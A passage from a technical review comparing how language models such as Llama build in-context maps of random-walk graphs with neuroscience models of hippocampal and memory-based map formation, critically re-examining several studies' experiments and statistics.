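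The eigenvectors they plotted for this graph differ from the word positions that the theorem predicts. The theorem applies to the word vectors after each is multiplied by the square root of the word's total link strength, which is largest for inner words. In the plotted eigenvectors, the middle gap of the 4×4 grid is about 2.8 times as wide as the outer gaps. Undoing the multiplication reduces this ratio to between 1.3 and 1.4, about the same as the 1.4 of ordinary spectral coordinates. Arditi's single mixing step, which ignores visit frequency, makes the middle gap about twice as wide as the outer gaps. All of these layouts have compressed edges, so deciding between the explanations would require measuring the gaps in Llama's layout.

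The theory also predicts that the model will tolerate errors in the prompt, because random errors mostly affect rough patterns. To test this, Yang and colleagues gave the walk a 1 percent chance of jumping to a random word at each step. As the prompt grew, the number of invalid transitions in the last 500 words of the input stayed about constant, but the number in the model's output fell to zero.

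Copying would probably pass this test too. After enough text, each valid neighbour has followed the current word hundreds of times as often as any one wrong word. A circuit that predicts the most frequent successor would therefore make no errors, with or without a low-frequency bias. The result would be evidence against copying only if the output had been sampled in proportion to the model's probabilities, and Yang and colleagues do not say how they chose the output.

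They also suggest that the low-frequency bias lets a prompt erase the words' ordinary meanings, because most differences between those meanings don't vary smoothly over the new graph. This explanation fits the random words better than the days of the week, whose ordinary circle remained in the first two components even after the model had learned to predict from the shuffled ring. At the depth and prompt lengths that researchers have tested, the bias weakens old structure but doesn't necessarily remove it.

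### Whether predictions depend on the layout

Park and colleagues gave the current word the leading components of each of the other words in turn, using 1,000 prompts. The table shows the total probability that Llama assigned to the neighbours of the word that supplied the components, with a random vector as a control.

| Graph | No change | Random vector | Two components replaced | Three components replaced |
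|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Square grid | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

For the hexagonal lattice, the paper reports that valid neighbours had a total probability of 0.69 with two components replaced, and that one of the model's top three predictions was a valid neighbour in 32 percent of cases. These figures are incompatible. A word in this lattice has at most three neighbours, so if none of them is among the top three predictions, their combined probability is at most 0.5. The average could then be no higher than 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66. The two columns are probably swapped, which would make 0.69 the top-three rate and the probability about 0.3, still far above the 0.05 found with no components replaced.

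Park and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and conclude that the components have some causal role but do not fully explain the predictions. The result also fits the copying account. Each word has its own place in the layout, so moving bird's vector to math's position also makes it more like math's vector. An induction head that received the altered vector would attend to the words that came after math, which are math's neighbours, without using the map as a whole.

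Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the layout instead of altering it. Ransome ran ten walks with the same 16 words in the same places, found the plane of the first two components for each walk, and combined these planes into a three-dimensional subspace that captured 93 percent of their variation. Deleting this subspace from the model's vectors lowered accuracy from 89.4 to 69.5 percent, while accuracy was 89.7 percent after deleting a random three-dimensional subspace.

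The drop of 20 points shows that something in the subspace matters, but the random control is weak. Three random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space capture almost nothing of the 16 words' vectors, whereas the leading components capture as much of the difference between words as any three directions can. A better control would remove three directions that also distinguish the words strongly but do not show the grid.

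Ransome then combined the deletion with Arditi's method of removing heads. Accuracy was 28 percent without the top 32 "copy heads" and 20 percent when the subspace was deleted as well. That is about chance, which is 19.8 percent. Ransome gives chance as 18.8 percent by weighting the 16 words equally, but a walk spends more time at words with many neighbours. Because the two effects add up, Ransome concludes that the layout is part of how the heads help the model predict and is not merely a by-product.

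The copy heads may be previous-token heads, since the figures match those Arditi obtained by removing previous-token heads. That removal had already destroyed the grid, so if these are the same kind of heads, deleting the subspace afterwards could not have lowered accuracy by removing the grid. The deletion must have removed something else, most likely information about which word is which.

Arditi found that removing the top 32 induction heads left the grid in place, and that only removing previous-token heads disrupted it. Ransome, however, reports Arditi as finding that removing the induction heads destroys both performance and geometry. Researchers sometimes use "induction head" for the whole circuit, which may explain the error. The distinction is central to Arditi's argument because removing only the induction heads shows that the model can keep the layout after losing much of its ability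 to predict.

Another of Ransome's results supports neighbour mixing. When the words kept the same positions, different walks put the grid in nearly the same plane of the model's vector space. When Ransome shuffled the words' positions, the new plane was barely aligned with the old one. Under neighbour mixing, the plane is a combination of the words' own vectors, weighted by each word's position in the grid, so moving the words should change the plane. If the model used a general-purpose space for maps, the plane would have stayed the same.

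According to the copying account, an induction head finds "sand" by its label "came after apple", and averaging such labels over many visits produces the layout. Damaging the directions that carry the labels would then harm predictions even if no part of the model uses the layout.

### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that Llama both copies transitions and infers the graph. They built prompts from 100-word stretches, each from a walk on either a 4×4 grid or a 16-word ring. In one version, both graphs used the same 16 words. When prompts contained equal amounts of both graphs, PCA plots of each word's average representation showed traces of both, which they describe as lying in orthogonal subspaces. They argue that copying local transitions would have produced a single blended representation instead of two separable layouts.

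Neighbour mixing provides a counterexample, in which a blended representation contains two complete rings in orthogonal planes. Suppose seven words are arranged in a circle, with one ring linking each word to the next and another linking each word to the one two places on. If a prompt contains equal amounts of walks on both rings, each word's average receives half of its neighbour mixture from each ring. After one mixing step, the circle of one ring accounts for 61 percent of the centred variance and fills the first two components, while the circle of the other accounts for 31 percent and fills the third and fourth.

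The grid and the 16-word ring may not separate as cleanly as the layouts in this example, but the example shows that separable layouts are not evidence against copying. Orthogonality is not evidence against it either, because PCA always returns components at right angles. Kowalyshyn and colleagues propose next to measure the angles between the model's subspaces and the Laplacian eigenvectors of the graphs.

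Their energy measurements also conflict with their report that the layout and the model's accuracy develop together. They divide the Dirichlet energy by the spread of the vectors, so a lower value means a more graph-like layout. The value rises from 0.785 in short prompts to 0.828 at 1,400 words, but this change is smaller than the stated uncertainty of 0.076, so it is better read as no change than as a decline of the layout. If these values refer to the ring, as the surrounding text suggests, unrelated vectors would score about 1.07 and a perfect circle 0.08. Most of the spread among the words would then have little to do with the ring at either length.

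Kowalyshyn and colleagues also found that Llama needs more text to learn the grid than the ring, and they attribute this to a bias against complex graphs. They measure complexity by the length of a list of edges, which is 96 bits for the grid and 64 for the ring, and argue that induction heads would treat the two alike. However, the grid has 48 possible transitions and the ring has 32. In a walk of a given length, each transition therefore occurs two-thirds as often on the grid, so induction heads, which copy earlier transitions, would also need more text to learn the grid. The complexities and the numbers of transitions both have a ratio of 3 to 2, so comparing these two graphs cannot show which explanation is right.

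To find out which vectors control the predictions, the researchers used pairs of prompts, one from each graph, that ended in the same word. They replaced the vector at the last word of one prompt with the corresponding vector from the other. A score of 0 means that the model's predictions still favour the neighbours from the prompt it is reading, and 1 means that they have shifted fully to the neighbours from the other prompt. The average score over 200 pairs was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30.

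Any account would predict scores near 1 in late layers, because by layer 30 of 32 the vector at the last word already contains most of the model's prediction, however the model computed it.

In a related experiment, the researchers added the average difference between grid vectors and ring vectors to the vector for the last word of ring prompts. At the strongest setting, this moved Llama's preference 45 percent of the way towards the grid, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. So Llama represents which kind of prompt it is reading, but this need not involve the graph's shape. Words on the grid have three neighbours on average and words on the ring have two, so the added vector might only make the model less certain of its next word. That could be enough to bring it close to the halfway point, where it prefers neither graph.

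By layer 30, the inserted vector also clearly favoured neighbours whose link to the last word never appeared in the prompt the model was reading. This is the researchers' strongest argument that the model relies on more than remembered transitions. But only the prompt that received the vector lacked those links. The prompt that supplied it was 1,400 words long and would have crossed each link about 29 times in each direction on the grid, or 44 times on the ring. The model could have copied these neighbours from the supplying prompt before the researchers moved the vector.

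## Whether the brain's candidate mechanisms match the model's

Copying a trace of each word into the next one is enough to produce a rough map of a graph, and this seems to explain much of Llama's layout. Neuroscientists have three main proposals for how a brain could form a similar map. It might learn to predict upcoming items, tie each item to a slowly changing context, or keep a code for positions in the graph and attach items to it. They developed these ideas mostly to explain how rats navigate and how people recall word lists.

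### Predicting what comes next

Each place cell in the hippocampus fires when an animal is in a particular place. In *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017) propose that a cell's firing reflects how often the animal can expect to visit that cell's place in the near future. If so, the activity of all the place cells when the animal is at one location is a row of the successor representation.

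The best evidence for this comes from rats that run repeatedly in one direction along a track. Their place fields stretch backwards, so a cell starts firing before the rat reaches the cell's place. If the cells only carried a fading trace of where the rat had been, they would instead keep firing after it left.

Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex, fire at regularly spaced points across a room. Stachenfeld and colleagues suggest that these cells represent eigenvectors of the successor representation, with negative values set to zero. These eigenvectors are closely related to the spectral coordinates. The proposal explains why grid patterns line up with the walls of a square room but have no consistent orientation in a circular one. In a circular room the eigenvectors can be rotated freely, as the circle for the six-word ring can.

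Stachenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some of their predictions fail. Their theory predicts larger place fields near a reward, where the animal lingers, but in a water maze the fields were about the same size everywhere. In rectangular rooms the eigenvectors can have different spacings along the room's length and width, whereas the spacing of real grid cells is roughly constant in all directions. Other researchers got more realistic grids from a similar calculation by forbidding negative values and no longer requiring the patterns to be orthogonal.

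In *Neurobiological successor features for spatial navigation*, de Cothi and Barry (2020) object that dividing a room into discrete states is subjective. They based their version of the model on cells that respond to the distance and direction of walls. The objection matters less for graph learning, where the pictures are the states.

Later tests have been broadly favourable but indirect. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* applied the learning rule to the recorded paths of rodents and produced simulated cells resembling those in the subiculum, the hippocampus's main output region. A seminar abstract in World Wide's *successor representation* listing reports that people remembered positions less accurately in a trapezoidal virtual room than in a square one. The eigenvector model predicts this, but so does any model in which a trapezoid distorts the grid.

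To compare the proposal with Llama, we need the rule that learns the successor representation. When item j follows item i, temporal difference learning changes the row for i by

η × (eᵢ + γ × row j − row i)

Here eᵢ has a 1 for item i and zeros elsewhere, and η is the learning rate. On a random walk, j is a random neighbour of i, so over many visits the rule blends each row with the rows of its neighbours. Stachenfeld and colleagues start from the identity matrix, in which each item predicts only itself. One averaged round of updates to this matrix, with η = 1, gives I + γT. With γ = 1, this is the same neighbour mixing that Arditi applied to random vectors.

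The two processes diverge over further rounds. Temporal difference learning adds the item's own code, eᵢ, again in every round, so on the six-word ring with γ = 0.9 the circle's share of the variance settles at 84 percent. Repeated mixing across transformer layers instead pushes that share towards 100 percent. Yang and colleagues found that smooth patterns strengthen through Llama's layers, but their measurements don't show how far this would go.

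The evidence that Llama itself learns by temporal differences comes from Demircan and colleagues, who zeroed the feature that best tracked the error signal. Features in later layers then matched the successor representation less well, as expected if the error helps build it. However, the correlation with the error recovered quickly in those layers, so the information must also be available elsewhere. Finding a signal that correlates with an error is also weaker evidence than showing that the model uses it to correct a stored prediction. Demircan and colleagues do not identify the circuit that produces these signals, but they suggest induction heads as a possibility.

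The learning rule doesn't explain how neurons could carry it out either. *Neural learning rules for generating flexible predictions and computing the successor representation* (Fang, Aronov and colleagues, 2022) shows that a recurrent network, whose neurons feed back on one another, computes the successor representation if its connection strengths match the transition probabilities. Each pass around the loop adds one more step into the future. A transformer's layers might add steps in a similar way, but the number of layers is fixed, and the transitions have to come from the prompt because the connection strengths don't change.

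*Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession* (George, de Cothi and colleagues, 2023) connects predictive maps to two known features of the brain. Within each cycle of the hippocampus's theta rhythm, cells for nearer places fire before cells for places further ahead. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) then strengthens connections from cells that fire earlier to cells that fire just after them. A transformer reading a prompt has no counterpart to either feature.

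### A context that drifts

People who recall a list of words in any order tend to follow one word with another that they studied close to it, more often one that came after than one that came before. The temporal context model explains this with a running average of recent experience. Its successor, the contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), updates the context t at each word by

tᵢ = ρtᵢ₋₁ + β × (input from word i)

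The learner associates each word with the context in which it appeared. Recalling a word brings back its context, which brings back other words with similar contexts.

If each word's input is its own vector, the context is a sum of past words with fading weights β, βρ, βρ² and so on. On average, this sum has the same form as a forecast, as does any fading trace of such a random walk. Just after a given word, the context averages to that word's row of β(I + ρT + ρ²T² + …), which is the successor representation with discount ρ, scaled by β.

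CMR ties each word to the context from just before it appeared, and that context is on average βT(I − ρT)⁻¹. Apart from a constant factor, this is the memory-error estimate that Lynn and colleagues fitted to key presses, with h = ρ. Both results assume that ρ is fixed, but in the full CMR model ρ varies to keep the context vector at a constant length.

Neighbour mixing, I + T, resembles the first two terms of this sum, but it gives the neighbours as much total weight as the word itself. CMR produces human-like recall with β = 0.7, for which ρ is also about 0.7 when no words repeat. On the six-word ring, the results for the context just after each word are:

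| Process | Circle's share of the variance | Squared distances, one to three links |
|---|---|---|
| One round of neighbour mixing | 90 percent | 1 to 2.5 to 3 |
| Drifting context, ρ = 0.7 | 77 percent | 1 to 1.9 to 2.2 |

Drifting context thus gives a less perfect circle despite its longer memory. A larger ring would distinguish it more clearly from neighbour mixing. After one round of mixing, all pairs three or more links apart are equally distant because their mixtures share no words, while under drifting context the distance keeps growing with the number of links.

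### Induction heads and human recall

Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, connect CMR to induction heads directly. They distinguish two circuits that can both find what followed an earlier appearance of the current word:

- K-composition is the circuit of previous-token and induction heads in which Arditi located neighbour mixing.
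- In Q-composition, a duplicate-token head finds an earlier appearance of the current word and passes on its position. A second head then attends to the position after it.

CMR corresponds to Q-composition. Going from a word to its stored context is like finding the word's earlier position, and going from that context to another word is like attending to the next position. CMR retrieves a context by adding up all the stored contexts, each weighted by how similar its word is to the current one. This is the same calculation as attention without the softmax, the step that turns raw scores into weights that add up to 1.

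CMR and transformers still represent position differently. CMR computes each context from the previous one, whereas ordinary transformers assign positions without such sequential updates. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that deep transformers might build up a similar context in the residual stream, but they did not test this.

The layout depends heavily on which circuit the model uses. Q-composition passes on positions, so a model could use it to predict the next word without blending any word's vector with its neighbours'. In CMR, the blending comes from the drifting context, which standard transformers lack. The formal link is therefore good evidence that both learners retrieve the next item in the same way, but it doesn't explain why either would form a map.

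Ji-An and colleagues gave 12 models, including Llama3-8B, a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how attention in the second copy depended on distance from the matching token in the first. Induction heads attended mostly to tokens near the match, and more to those after it than before it, a pattern similar to human recall. CMR fitted the top 20 induction heads with an average squared error of 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of adjustable parameters.

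CMR fits induction heads well, but the fit is not specific to them. It also fitted a duplicate-token head, which attends mainly to the matching token itself. Ji-An and colleagues then removed the 10% of heads that CMR fitted best. In most models, this reduced the benefit of earlier text for predicting ordinary web text more than removing random heads did. They caution that other heads may compensate, and that the removed heads may matter for reasons unrelated to their resemblance to human memory.

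Graph tracing would be a demanding test of this resemblance. If a square grid is coloured like a chessboard, every step changes colour, so a word two steps after an earlier "apple" is never a neighbour of apple. A head with human-like spread would give some weight to such words, and the model would have to cancel their effect to predict well. Late in the prompt, Llama gives about 0.90 of its probability to valid words, which leaves at most about 0.10 for these errors. Researchers could check whether words two links away get more of that remainder than words four links away, which would parallel how people respond to forbidden transitions.

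### Structure kept apart from content

Prediction and drifting context both build a new map from the items themselves. The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine, by Whittington and colleagues, instead learns how positions in a given type of graph relate to one another, then attaches new items to those positions. It represents the position as g, the item as x, and the combination of the two as p. Each move updates g, so that going one step south, east, north and west returns g to its starting value. The network stores each p in its fast-changing connections and later uses g to retrieve the item at that position.

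After training on many grids, the network can predict the item at a node when it returns there by a link it has never used. Its g units resemble grid cells and its p units resemble place cells. The p units keep part of their relationship to the g units when the environment changes. This led to the prediction that rodents' place cells keep part of their relationship to grid cells, even though their preferred locations seem to change at random when an animal enters a new environment. Whittington and colleagues found this in two sets of recordings. They measured how strongly each grid cell fired at each place cell's preferred location, and the correlation between environments was 0.32 in rats and 0.27 in mice, compared with 0.31 in the network.

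In *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) show that this memory is close to transformer attention. Retrieving a memory means adding up all the stored p vectors, each weighted by its match with the query. Since the query contains only a position, the retrieved item simplifies to

(αg̃ₜG̃ᵀ)X̃

where g̃ₜ is the present position, G̃ and X̃ hold the past positions and items, and α is a constant. Attention has the form softmax(g̃ₜG̃ᵀ/√d)X̃, where d is the length of the vectors. The derivation covers one step of retrieval without the network's usual nonlinearity. It also assumes that training makes certain weights on the memories constant.

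To turn a transformer into this model, the researchers made three modifications, which concern the queries, keys and values of attention (what a position looks for, what it is matched by, and what it passes on). Llama's design satisfies only part of what they require:

| Part | Modified transformer | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | Identical, and computed only from position codes | Separate, and computed from the whole residual stream |
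| Values | Computed only from items | Computed from the whole residual stream |
| Available memories | Earlier steps only | Earlier tokens and the current one |
| Position code | Learned, and updated by each move | A fixed function of the token's place in the text |

The position code is the most important difference. Llama uses rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their place in the text. The angle at the 50th word is the same whatever path the walk has taken. Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *MapFormers*, make the angle depend on the input, so that the rotations can add up to a position on a map. They note that fixing the angle produces standard rotary encoding. They built their models partly because the modified transformer must update its position codes one step at a time, which makes it impractical at large scale. Their faster method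 works when the order of moves doesn't matter, as on a grid, where north then east leads to the same place as east then north.

Like most of the human experiments, graph tracing also omits the moves between nodes, so a system that tracks position by adding up moves lacks the input it needs.

A separate position code would have to stay the same when the items change, and the evidence for one in language models is mixed. With Ransome's shuffled grids, the layout in Llama moved to a nearly unrelated plane, which is evidence against such a code. But Demircan and colleagues could identify border nodes with a classifier that had not been trained on those nodes' words. Llama therefore represents at least one structural property independently of the words, though perhaps not position. In people, Mark and colleagues found activity patterns shared by two hexagonal grids with different pictures, which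 is closer to what the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine predicts.

### Could association explain the human maps?

If neighbour mixing can produce Llama's map as a by-product of copying, the human map might be a by-product of associating items seen together. Whether it is depends on what an association can contain.

Links between neighbours alone can't explain the slower responses to longer forbidden jumps that Lynn and colleagues found, or the preference for unheard transitions within a community that Benjamin and colleagues found.

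One round of neighbour mixing explains more, because it also makes items two links apart similar. This would account for the difference between pairs two and three links apart in the fMRI adaptation data of Garvert and colleagues. It would not explain the same difference in the cells of the patients tested on the diamond-shaped graph, because after one round a cell would respond only to its preferred picture and that picture's neighbours. Explaining the cell data would require either more rounds of mixing or a memory that reaches further back, though these data come from only five patients.

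Association with a longer memory could explain all of these results. Hebbian learning strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, and Benjamin and colleagues reproduced the bias in people's judgements with only a small change to this rule. The modified rule could operate in many brain regions and needs no special arrangement of neurons. Benjamin and colleagues also tested a model that depends on the structure of the hippocampus.

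The patterns shared between hexagonal grids are harder to explain by association, because associations among one set of pictures can't carry over to another. In the virtual-arena study by Garvert and colleagues, participants made choices for which only spatial location mattered. As they did so, the spatial map in the hippocampus grew stronger and the predictive map weaker. A signal in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, tracked which map better predicted the outcomes. Association could have created both maps, but another process would have to adjust the balance between them. However, the participants had learned by exploring the arena freely, so the result may not extend to people who passively watch a random walk.

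In language models, researchers can remove attention heads and test whether the map remains. The nearest evidence for brains comes from damage to the entorhinal cortex. According to Stachenfeld and colleagues, this damage impairs navigation but not recognition of locations. That doesn't show how the damage would affect a map of pictures.

### Formal, empirical and untested resemblances

| Comparison | Formal result | Empirical result | Not yet tested |
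|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal difference learning and Llama | One averaged round of updates is neighbour mixing | Some of Llama's features track the successor representation and the error signal | Whether Llama uses the error to correct a stored prediction |
| Drifting context and neighbour mixing | Both blend each item with those before it | Both fit the general closeness of neighbours | Whether Llama's distances keep growing beyond three links, as context predicts |
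| CMR and induction heads | CMR is close to a Q-composition circuit with linear attention | CMR fits how attention varies with distance in 12 models | Whether the same heads show this pattern on a random walk |
| Tolman-Eichenbaum machine and transformers | Its memory is close to attention after specific modifications | The modified transformer learns grid-like position codes | Whether Llama builds a movable position code in its residual stream |

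The formal results are weaker evidence of a common mechanism than they may seem, because prediction and memory produce similar maps when every link runs both ways. One-way links would distinguish the two mechanisms. If two words have the same successors but different predecessors, a predictive code represents them similarly, while a trace of preceding words represents them differently. The reverse is true if they have the same predecessors but different successors.

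Researchers could run this experiment with both people and language models. In a language model, they would need to look at the earlier layers, because by the last layers any model that predicts well will have similar representations for words with the same successors, whatever its mechanism. In rats, the backward stretching of place fields already favours prediction.

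## Whether people and models can use the structure they have learned

Researchers can recover some information about the graph from patients' neurons and from a language model's vectors, but a person or a model could hold this information without using it. Altering the layout of Llama's vectors changed its next-word predictions, but a model could make such predictions just by copying transitions it has already seen. A stricter test requires information that no single transition contains, such as which of two words is closer to a third in the graph.

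*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* calls a representation "deployable" in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there, and "inert" if it doesn't. A representation is "flexibly deployable" if it also plays that role in contexts other than the one that produced it.

Brains, too, can apparently hold signals that do not affect behavior. In *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps*, people used the relative positions of targets in one context to infer their positions in another. Activity in several brain regions varied with the direction of movement in a pattern that repeated every 60 degrees, as grid cells would produce. In the right parietal cortex, this pattern rotated to fit the new context, as expected if people used it to transfer what they knew. But it rotated too slowly to explain how quickly they transferred that knowledge,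 and it did not correlate with their performance.

### Predicting the next word after a delay

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* tested whether language models can use the structure they have learned by putting the sequence in two places. In one version, the sequence began the model's own reply, and the model only had to continue it. In the other, the sequence was in the user's message, so several formatting tokens separated its last word from the point where the model had to predict the next one. For each combination of model and graph, the paper chose the prompt length at which the layout fitted the graph best, then tested 1,000 assignments of words to nodes.

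The Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models reliably gave a valid word when they continued their own reply, but they struggled when the sequence was in the user's message. Longer prompts did not help. The layout of their representations was no worse in the user's message, and if anything slightly better, so a good layout is not enough for a valid prediction a few tokens later.

The copying account offers a simple explanation. When the model continues its own reply, the current token is the last word of the sequence, and an induction head can look up what followed that word earlier. After the formatting tokens, the current token is not in the graph, so the model has to retrieve the last word before it can look up that word's successors. It may fail at this extra step. If this explanation is right, the layout may contribute little to the prediction in either version.

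### Applying a rule to the words

The same researchers devised a harder task, adaptive world modelling. After the sequence, the prompt lists pairs of words related by a rule, such as "two steps down the grid", without stating the rule. It then gives a new word, and the model must supply its partner. Because the words are placed arbitrarily on the grid, the model can learn their positions only from the sequence.

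With the one-step rule, a model could name a random neighbour of the given word and score 33.3 percent on a 4×4 grid, 31.2 percent on a 5×5 grid, 53.3 percent on a 16-word line and 52.1 percent on a 25-word line. All the open models struggled with the task. Their better results included about 40 percent on the 4×4 grid, for both the one-step and the two-step rule.

Even a score of 40 percent is possible without much knowledge of the grid. Only eight words on a 4×4 grid have a partner two steps down, and the prompt lists six of these pairs. No word belongs to more than one pair, so a model can rule out the 12 words in the examples as well as the word in the question. A guess among the remaining three words is right a third of the time. For the one-step rule, the prompt lists ten of the twelve pairs. A model that picked a random neighbour but skipped words already listed as answers would be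 right about 59 percent of the time, well above what the models achieved.

When the prompt gave each word's coordinates instead of a walk, some models scored above 75 percent on the 4×4 grid, so the models' difficulty was not mainly with learning a rule from examples. The words' vectors reflected the grid less well in the list of examples than in the walk. Neighbour mixing predicts this, because a word in the list no longer comes straight after one of its neighbours.

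They then tested four commercial models from 2025 that can write out intermediate reasoning before answering: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Each received a walk of 1,500 words or 1,500 pairs of neighbours. Some did fairly well on lines with the one-step and two-step rules, but accuracy collapsed on grids. A line may be easier because a model can write out the whole order by chaining pairs, whereas on a grid it must keep two dimensions consistent.

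Both Gemini models had almost perfect scores when given explicit coordinates. When the researchers asked them to describe the structure behind a walk, the models usually mentioned a grid of the right size, although the marking didn't check whether they had put the words in the right places. Telling the commercial models the size of the grid improved their accuracy on the rules but did not make it perfect. Limiting reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did better with no reasoning at all.

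### Worked examples with other words

The failures on grids depend partly on how the prompt presents the task. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put complete worked examples before the question. Each example contained its own random walk, list of pairs and correct answer, with the words in new places. The rule was always two steps to the right. The five kinds of graph included 4×4 and 5×5 grids and a grid that wraps around at its edges.

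The walks were short, at 48 to 80 words long. The researchers left out any question whose answer appeared exactly two positions before or after the given word in the walk, so a model could not copy the two-step move from the text.

They tested three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 300 questions per graph with between 0 and 32 demonstrations. All three improved on every graph with more demonstrations, though the gains levelled off. Models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families also improved, as did three commercial models told to answer with one item and no explanation. One of the commercial models, GPT-6.1-Terra, scored above 80 percent with 32 demonstrations. The collapse on grids in 2025 was therefore not a fixed limit of language models.

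Some of the improvement has nothing to do with the graph. Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the words of the final walk, which destroys the information about neighbours but leaves the example pairs intact. The Qwen3 models did almost as well as before, so most of their gains probably came from eliminating words. The commercial models did clearly worse, which shows that they were using the order of the words.

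The researchers also looked only at answers among the three words left after elimination on the 4×4 grid. With demonstrations, the share of these answers that were correct exceeded the one third expected from guessing, modestly for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and substantially for the larger models. They conclude that elimination accounts for much of the improvement but not all.

But shuffling also removes another shortcut. A walk on a square grid alternates between the two colours of a chessboard, and the square two steps to the right of any square has the same colour. A model could therefore work out the colour of a word's square from whether the word appears at odd or even positions in the walk. By combining this with elimination, it could score about 71 percent on the 4×4 grid without knowing which words are neighbours. Worse performance on a shuffled walk is therefore weaker evidence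 for a map than it appears, although scores above 80 percent on this grid would require more than this shortcut.

### The layout moves but gets no clearer

Demonstrations might improve the answers by making the layout more accurate. To check, Matsutani and colleagues trained a linear probe, which projects the words' vectors into a few dimensions and predicts that two words are neighbours if they lie close together there. The probe's score is the probability that it places a random pair of neighbours closer together than a random pair of non-neighbours, so guessing gives 0.5.

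The table shows averages over five repetitions for the smallest Qwen3 model on the 4×4 grid. Overlap is 1 if two probes use the same plane and 0 if their planes are at right angles.

| Measure | Layer 4 | Layer 20 | Layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score, no demonstrations | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Probe score, 16 demonstrations | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Probe trained with none, tested with 16 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
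| Overlap of planes, none and 16 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Overlap of planes, 16 and 32 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

Demonstrations improve the model's answers, but the probe does no better with them than without them, so the model's layout stays about as accurate as before. The plane in which the probe finds the layout does change. In later layers, a probe trained without demonstrations works less well once they are present, while the planes for 16 and 32 demonstrations are nearly the same.

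Matsutani and colleagues also report that the average shift in the vectors is almost at right angles to the plane of the layout. This is weak evidence that the layout moved, because a random direction in this model's 2,560-dimensional space would make an angle of about 88 degrees with any given plane. The overlaps are better evidence.

To find out whether the model's answers depend on the layout, the researchers repeatedly trained a probe and removed the directions it had found. As a control, they removed random directions, matched in number and in how much they changed the vectors. They measured how far each removal lowered the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. For the three Qwen3 models on five graphs, their 15 results average out as follows:

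| Directions removed | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Those carrying graph information | 0.085 | 0.083 |
| Random | 0.176 | 0.062 |

Matsutani and colleagues compare the harm from removing graph information with the harm from a random removal. In all 15 cases, demonstrations made removing graph information more harmful relative to the random removal, and 12 of these changes were statistically significant. The researchers interpret this as greater use of the layout.

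On average, removing graph information lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 8 percent of its value, both with and without demonstrations. The gap between the effects of this removal and random damage changed because random damage became less harmful with demonstrations, which it did in all 15 cases. The results are good evidence that demonstrations make the model's answers more robust to arbitrary changes, but weaker evidence that they make the answers depend more on the graph. The removal was also far from complete. After 20 rounds, a new probe at layer 20 of the smallest model still scored about 0.7, so the answers could depend more on graph information than these results show.

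Other measurements suggest how demonstrations might help. With more demonstrations, the vectors of words in the list of example pairs reflected the grid better. The layout had been weak in those vectors in the earlier study. In the middle and later layers, the point where the model answers also put less attention on the example pairs and more on the walk. A direct test would be to move the layout into its new plane without demonstrations and see whether the answers improve.

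### Following links or reading off positions

Someone who knows which words are neighbours can find a word two steps away by following one link and then another, or by giving every word a position in advance and reading the answer from those positions. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, examined which method language models use for relations stated in a prompt.

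In a typical prompt, Alice has a daughter, Beth, who has a daughter, Carol. The model then has to answer a question about Alice and Carol, whose relationship is not given in the prompt. The researchers tested 11 open models, ranging from about 600 million to 70 billion parameters, on 14 kinds of problem, including family trees and age comparisons. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could infer unstated relationships, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

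To see how the models stored the relations, the researchers combined vectors from two prompts. Carol is Beth's daughter in both, but Beth is Alice's daughter in the original prompt and Alice's mother in the altered one. The researchers kept the vectors for the relation between Alice and Beth from the original prompt and took those for the relation between Beth and Carol from the altered one. If the vectors from the altered prompt encode only the link between Beth and Carol, the model should still identify Carol as Alice's granddaughter. If Carol's vector encodes a position worked out from everything before it, the model should identify her as Alice's sister.

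The models' answers generally matched the first prediction, which means they had stored separate links and combined them only when the question required it. But in some cases, mostly family trees, the answers shifted towards the second prediction and sometimes came close to it, and the researchers don't know why.

Qin and colleagues also found that a person's name and role, such as being in the middle of the chain, contribute separately to a vector. They estimated the difference between two roles from prompts about other people, then added it to one person's vectors and subtracted it from another's. The model then answered as if the two people had swapped roles. This is clearer evidence than any from graph tracing that a model can represent structure separately from content.

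The finding may not extend to random walks. A phrase like "has daughter" specifies the kind of link and its direction, whereas a walk shows only that two words are neighbours. Family trees and age comparisons are also common in training text, so the models may have learned these roles before they read the prompt. With only three names, a model also gains little from giving everyone a position in advance, but it might gain much more on a 16-word grid.

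People also seem to combine links when they need them. In *Humans can navigate complex graph structures acquired during latent learning*, Rmus, Ritz and colleagues (2022) showed 77 people pairs of objects from a graph with 12 nodes and 16 links. The 704 pairs appeared in random order for a second each, while participants watched for rotated objects. Participants knew their memory of the pairs would be tested, but not that the pairs formed a graph.

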